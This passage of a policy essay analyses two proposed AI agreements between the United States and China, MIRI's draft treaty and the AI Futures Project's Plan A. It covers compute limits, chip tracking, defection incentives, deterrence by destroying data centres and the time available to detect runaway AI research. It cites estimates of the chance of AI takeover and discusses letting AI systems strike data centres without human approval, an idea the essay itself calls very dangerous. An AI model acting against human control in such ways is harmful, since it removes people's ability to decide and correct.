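An end date gives both sides a chance to renegotiate, and each can threaten to let the agreement lapse. In 2021, the United States and Russia extended New START for five years without conditions. Some American experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating in good faith about weapons outside the treaty, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. A shorter term would have given Washington more leverage, but the treaty might have expired sooner. The NPT's parties, by contrast, agreed to an initial 25 years and then made the treaty permanent in 1995.

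A rolling term could avoid much of the danger near an end date. For example, each annual review could add a year to a ten-year agreement unless a party objects, so the end would stay about ten years away while everyone is satisfied. If a party objected, the others would have ten years to change its mind. According to the earlier table of end dates, complying would still be in each party's interest at first if detection took up to three years. The agreement would also need an ordinary withdrawal clause, since few governments would promise to wait ten years to leave in an emergency.

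### Rebuilding trust after a violation

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement can recover from a violation if the violator hasn't gained too large an advantage. But one secret data centre suggests there may be others, so Aarne and Petrie propose that the violator accept more intrusive inspections for a time. South Africa did something similar in 1993. It revealed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, and it opened its records and former weapons sites to international inspectors.

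The number of inspections needed depends on how suspicious the other side has become. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance of a second secret site, and each round of inspections would have a 70% chance of finding the site if it exists. If the inspectors find nothing, the estimated chance falls to 23% after one round, 8% after two and below 3% after three. If every round uses the same methods and visits the same places, the other side learns much less from the later ones.

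Inspections can't remove an advantage the violator has already gained. The violator could delete the forbidden model in front of inspectors, but its researchers would remember how they built it. To restore the balance, the violator could move some of its chips to a neutral country or accept a lower cap for a few years. The other side would have to estimate how large a lead the violation had produced, and its estimate would probably be higher than what the violator admitted.

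## Testing two detailed proposals for an AI agreement

Two published proposals are detailed enough for a drafter to test with the methods described so far. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement in November 2025 and a later version in 2026. The agreement would stop work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040. Both start with a deal between the United States and China. The questions for each are who gains by staying out, what restrains a state before verification works, how quickly the others detect cheating, who responds, and what happens when a state leaves or the agreement expires.

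### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition under an Executive Council. The United States and China would be its first members. Other powerful states could join later, but a smaller council can change the rules faster.

The coalition would limit training runs by the total number of calculations they use:

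| Calculations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed |

The upper limit is about a quarter of the calculations used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to any chips found.

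The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Without that ban, the chip limit would soon become ineffective. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to complete a prohibited run. But the number of calculations needed for a given level of capability has been falling by two-thirds every year. After two more years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in under seven months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of seven.

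Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview many of them. Inspectors would also check the medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

#### Who would stay out, and what restrains them at first

Most states would gain little by staying out, since the coalition would deny them chips and might sabotage their projects. The United States has the strongest reason to refuse, and the proposal lists the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. That lead may be small, since Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

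Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments. That risk might persuade a government to sign but not to stay in the agreement. By Aarne and Petrie's inequality, a government that puts the risk at 10% and values winning three times as much as the agreement would defect if it thought its chance of winning was above 37%. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

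Scher and colleagues would therefore introduce the agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 would fit the first stage. A state has little reason to defect from such measures, but they do nothing to stop it buying chips. Scher and colleagues warn that delay will spread chips more widely and give governments time to build secret facilities, which they think probably didn't exist in 2025. Governments that expect to register their clusters in the third stage also have a reason to hide some of them before then.

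#### How fast inspectors would have to be

How much time inspectors have depends on how many chips a state has hidden. This table uses the same speed per chip and assumes all the chips can work on one training run.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to complete a run of 10²⁴ calculations | Time to complete a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
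| 10,000 | 3 days | 9 or 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Satellites reliably find sites with roughly 10,000 of these chips. A site with 1,000 could go undetected and break the limit in a month. That would be a clear violation but probably not a dangerous one, since with today's methods the resulting model would be weaker than DeepSeek-R1. A project large enough to matter would need more chips, more time or better algorithms, each of which gives the other side another chance to notice it. Because the limit is low, a violation can be caught before it becomes dangerous, provided the research ban holds.

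#### The duty to disarm before leaving

A state that withdraws from the MIRI agreement has to spend twelve months helping the others neutralise its chip clusters. A state that leaves because it finds inspections too expensive might accept this, but one that leaves in order to race would be giving up the chips it needs.

Suppose a government with the payoffs used earlier comes to believe it would win a race, and so values racing at 4 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the agreement is worth 30 and an open breach is worth 40. Lawful withdrawal brings 3 during the notice year and perhaps nothing afterwards, when the government has no chips and its rival still does. The government will break the agreement openly, or in secret if it thinks it can avoid discovery.

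The duty may still be useful as an early test. If a state gives notice and then turns inspectors away, the other states learn within weeks that it means to keep its chips, and they can respond before the year ends.

It is hard to see who could impose the duty on the United States or China. As long as the two are the council's only members, neither can outvote the other. Scher and colleagues propose starting enforcement with diplomacy and sanctions and escalating, if necessary, to other ways of disrupting a project. As discussed earlier, neither power has much leverage over the other's chip supply. That leaves sabotage, which risks war. Washington and Beijing, acting together, could probably enforce the duty against almost any other country.

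#### Criticisms of an indefinite halt

The AI Futures Project has criticised an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S, without singling out MIRI's text. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's summary of Plan A and its supplements, reports that the group is sympathetic to Plan S but expects even a well-run version to "plausibly collapse within a decade or so". Safety researchers would have had only older models to study during the pause, so they would have made less progress by the time the race resumed. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that a pause can't stop every covert project, so the risk grows the longer the pause lasts.

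Scher and colleagues had already answered part of this by pointing out that early human-level AI, which plans for faster progress on safety usually rely on to do the research, might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy. Leaders are also free to end a long halt early.

Their answer on durability is weaker. They concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The treaty record doesn't settle whether that would happen within a decade, since the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for 29 years but in the Iran deal for less than three.

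Scher and colleagues also raise the objection that their own draft leaves the chips in existence, so a state that broke out of the agreement could move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and say they are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough. This is probably the weakest of their replies, because neither would be in place during the early stages.

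The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects AI arms control in general. It argues that China is behind in models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. This is a serious objection to any stage in which the parties can't check on each other. It is weaker once inspections begin, because China would then have to hide a large project while short of chips. The institute also argues against treating AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, because the real competition is over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. That objection applies less to the MIRI draft, which regulates all three.

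### Plan A

Plan A is a year-by-year story of what the AI Futures Project thinks governments should do. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Hamamoto sets out the schedule:

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their chips and pause all new training. |
| 2030 | Research restarts, in public and under joint rules. |
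| 2030 to 2035 | AI improves to the level of top human experts, mainly through more compute. |
| 2035 | Both sides stop making AI more capable and work on making it trustworthy. |
| 2040 | Regulators gradually allow progress towards superintelligence. |

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. In the scenario, most of the world has joined the Consortium by the end of 2029.

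#### Tracking the chips

The first declarations come from companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, declarations cover every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1% of sales can't be traced to a location, because smugglers kept no records or owners scrapped the chips. Satellite images reveal where half of those chips went, and both governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

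In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, puts the untracked share of compute at 1.5%. He reports the group's estimate that a state would need more than a decade to turn that compute into a decisive advantage.

If 2,800 chips are 0.001% of the total, 1% is 2.8 million. Working together, those chips would need about 15 minutes to complete a training run that MIRI would prohibit. In practice, hidden chips would probably be spread across many small sites that couldn't train one model together. The legal projects would also pull far ahead at first, since under Plan A the world's compute would reach 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, more than 200 times the 2029 stock. The decade estimate seems least reliable after 2035, when the legal projects stop advancing but a hidden one could continue. The hidden project would also have the legal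 projects' algorithms, because Plan A requires companies to publish them.

#### The first year

The measures for 2029 are meant to be crude but easy to check. Each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres and fits devices that confirm the chips are only running existing models. Alexander thinks this technology would take one or two years to get ready. If governments funded it in 2027, it could be available when the deal was signed. If they started in 2029, the training pause would depend on declarations and inspections for most of its first year, when a violator is most likely to go undetected.

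Neither Hamamoto nor Astral Codex Ten describes a separate response to a partner that cheats in that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, gives a general answer in a podcast interview excerpted by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He says that if the deal breaks down, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began, roughly restoring the earlier situation. In the first year there would be hardly any new data centres to destroy, so the other side's main response would be to resume training.

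That threat should restrain China, which would hold 8% of the world's compute before the deal and would expect to lose a race. It restrains the United States much less, because the US would be returning to a race in which it held 80% of compute. Early defection by the leader is therefore the greater concern.

Kokotajlo expects constant contact to help. He compares the deal to the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union, in which staff from both sides planned together every day. Hundreds of officials in regular contact might well notice trouble sooner than officials who met once a year. But he also notes that the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project at the time.

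#### Whether the United States would agree

China has fairly clear reasons to accept Plan A, since it is behind and the deal would bring it close to the frontier. By 2040 the United States would hold 35% of active compute, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. Other countries would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, so few of them would do better outside the deal.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that attract China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Good verification can't resolve this disagreement, which is about who ends up ahead. Forethought shares the worry and would prefer a version closer to the current balance of power.

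The AI Futures Project itself describes a similar scenario. In Plan C, one of the alternatives to Plan A, talks fail because China insists on checking compliance and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. According to Hamamoto, five of the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 3% to 15%.

Plan A's case for joining relies on the danger of racing instead. Co-author Eli Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under the plan and 25% in a race at nearly full speed. A government that believed both figures and was certain of winning the race would defect only if it valued victory at more than 2.9 times a safe outcome under the deal (0.72 / 0.25). But co-author Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race at 55%. Replacing Lifland's 25% with that figure lowers the threshold to 1.3, and a leader confident of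 winning might well defect.

Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. The United States wouldn't have to wait for Beijing, and it could show it was serious before asking for anything. But acting first would use up part of the American lead without a promise in return, so the restraint would have to be short or easy to reverse.

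#### Mutually assured compute destruction

After the first year, the group's main answer to defection is what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could easily attack the other's. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds switches that would let each state disable the other's new chips. The attacks would destroy hardware without killing people, which should make them less likely to start a war.

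Forethought doubts that a state would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return. Each country would be left with a reserve of compute proportional to its holdings before the deal, so the United States would go from having less than twice China's compute to having ten times as much. Punishing the violation would therefore worsen China's own position, and China might prefer to race.

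The same figures suggest that the threat deters China more effectively than it deters the United States. If China cheated, the United States would improve its relative position by destroying everything built since the deal. Plan A's main deterrent is therefore weakest against the leading state, which also has the least to fear in the first year.

Hamamoto describes a slightly different mechanism. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them to keep them out of American hands. This version of the threat is easier to believe because a state has more reason to seize a data centre than to blow one up. China would still know that if it tried to seize the American sites, it would lose its own.

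The losses would also extend far beyond data centres. Forethought points out that the victim would have to destroy chip factories and robot industries too, or the violator could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, those industries could make up most of the physical economy.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval, so that a government's hesitation can't prevent the strike. False alarms make that very dangerous. With 200 data centres tested monthly, as in the earlier example, even a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 tests would give a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

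#### The pause from 2035 to 2040

Confirming a violation takes time, and compute growth leaves less of it every year. This table combines the growth in compute given earlier with the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes runaway AI research about five times as fast. It supposes that such a runaway would take a year with the compute of 2030:

| Start of year | Compute compared with 2030 | Time the runaway would take |
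|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2035 | About 1,000 times | 3 days |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | 14 hours |

By this estimate, the five-year pause is at risk from its first day, because most of the growth has already happened and the other side would have about three days to detect a violation, confirm it, decide what to do and destroy the data centres. Gan's agreement ends at month 18.9 in the main example, when the response window is still almost seven months. That window measures something different, the time a follower needs to overtake a halted leader, but nobody has shown that governments could act within three days.

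The estimate could easily be too short. It assumes that the fivefold speedup repeats with every tenfold increase in compute, and experiments or chip production might hold research back well before then. If the true speedup were threefold, the runaway would still take about two weeks in 2035.

Forethought raised the problem when the plan was still a draft, and the plan's promise to destroy new compute is a response to it. In an online discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one participant proposed slowing the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. A reply called this one of about five plans that could compete with the published one. The AI Futures Project also conceded in the same discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

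Another critic, in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, thinks millions of expert-level AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. The reply is that all legal AI research would be regulated and transparent. That addresses the risk from honest companies, but a state that had decided to cheat would have the same expert-level AIs to help it.

Plan A handles expiry better than most fixed-term agreements would. The restart in 2040 is a shared step under regulation, so the parties don't expect a race when the pause ends. Rodriguez and Cox say the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has found a way to make AI trustworthy by then. This removes much of the reason to cheat in the last years. It also means that in 2039 each government would have to guess whether the pause had one year left or twenty.

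### The answers compared

| Question | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains by staying out? | Few states, apart from a United States that expects to win a race | Mainly the United States, which gives up most of its lead |
| What restrains a state before verification works? | Very little in the early stages, which ask for transparency but no limits | Declarations, inspectors and the threat to resume training, which is weak against the leader |
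| How fast do the others find cheating? | Probably in time for large projects; a site with 1,000 chips could break the limit within a month | Quickly in declared data centres once devices are fitted, but perhaps not within the three days available by 2035 |
| Who responds? | The coalition against smaller states; only the other power against the United States or China | The rival, by resuming training at first and later by destroying new data centres |
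| What happens on exit or expiry? | Twelve months of disarmament that a racing state would refuse; no fixed end date | Destruction of compute built since the deal; a joint restart in 2040 or a longer pause |

The MIRI agreement would be safer in its early stages if it began with a halt to new data centres and chip factories. The halt doesn't have to wait for inspectors, and it would reduce the number of chips a state could hide before registration begins.

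The proposal could also require some of the disarmament when states join rather than when they leave. If each state put part of its chips in a third country when it registered them, a state that later left would have fewer chips to race with, whether or not it honoured the twelve-month duty. The text should release the other parties from their limits as soon as a departing state refuses inspectors. Otherwise, they would be bound for the rest of the year while it prepared to race.

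Above all, Plan A needs working verification devices before anyone signs. If a crisis leads the parties to sign before the devices are ready, they could spend the first year with their large clusters divided into the small, separate groups of chips described earlier, which inspectors can check without new technology. A ceiling on chip production from the first day would do more than any later measure to preserve the response window, but it would leave safety researchers with less compute for the large, readable models that Plan A relies on.

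Plan A's other gap is that it gives China no leverage over the United States in 2029, because it puts only new American data centres in Mongolia, where China can reach them. The United States could move some of its existing chips there too. If it moved half of them, it would still have 40% of the world's compute at home, five times China's 8%, and China would have chips it could destroy in the first year.
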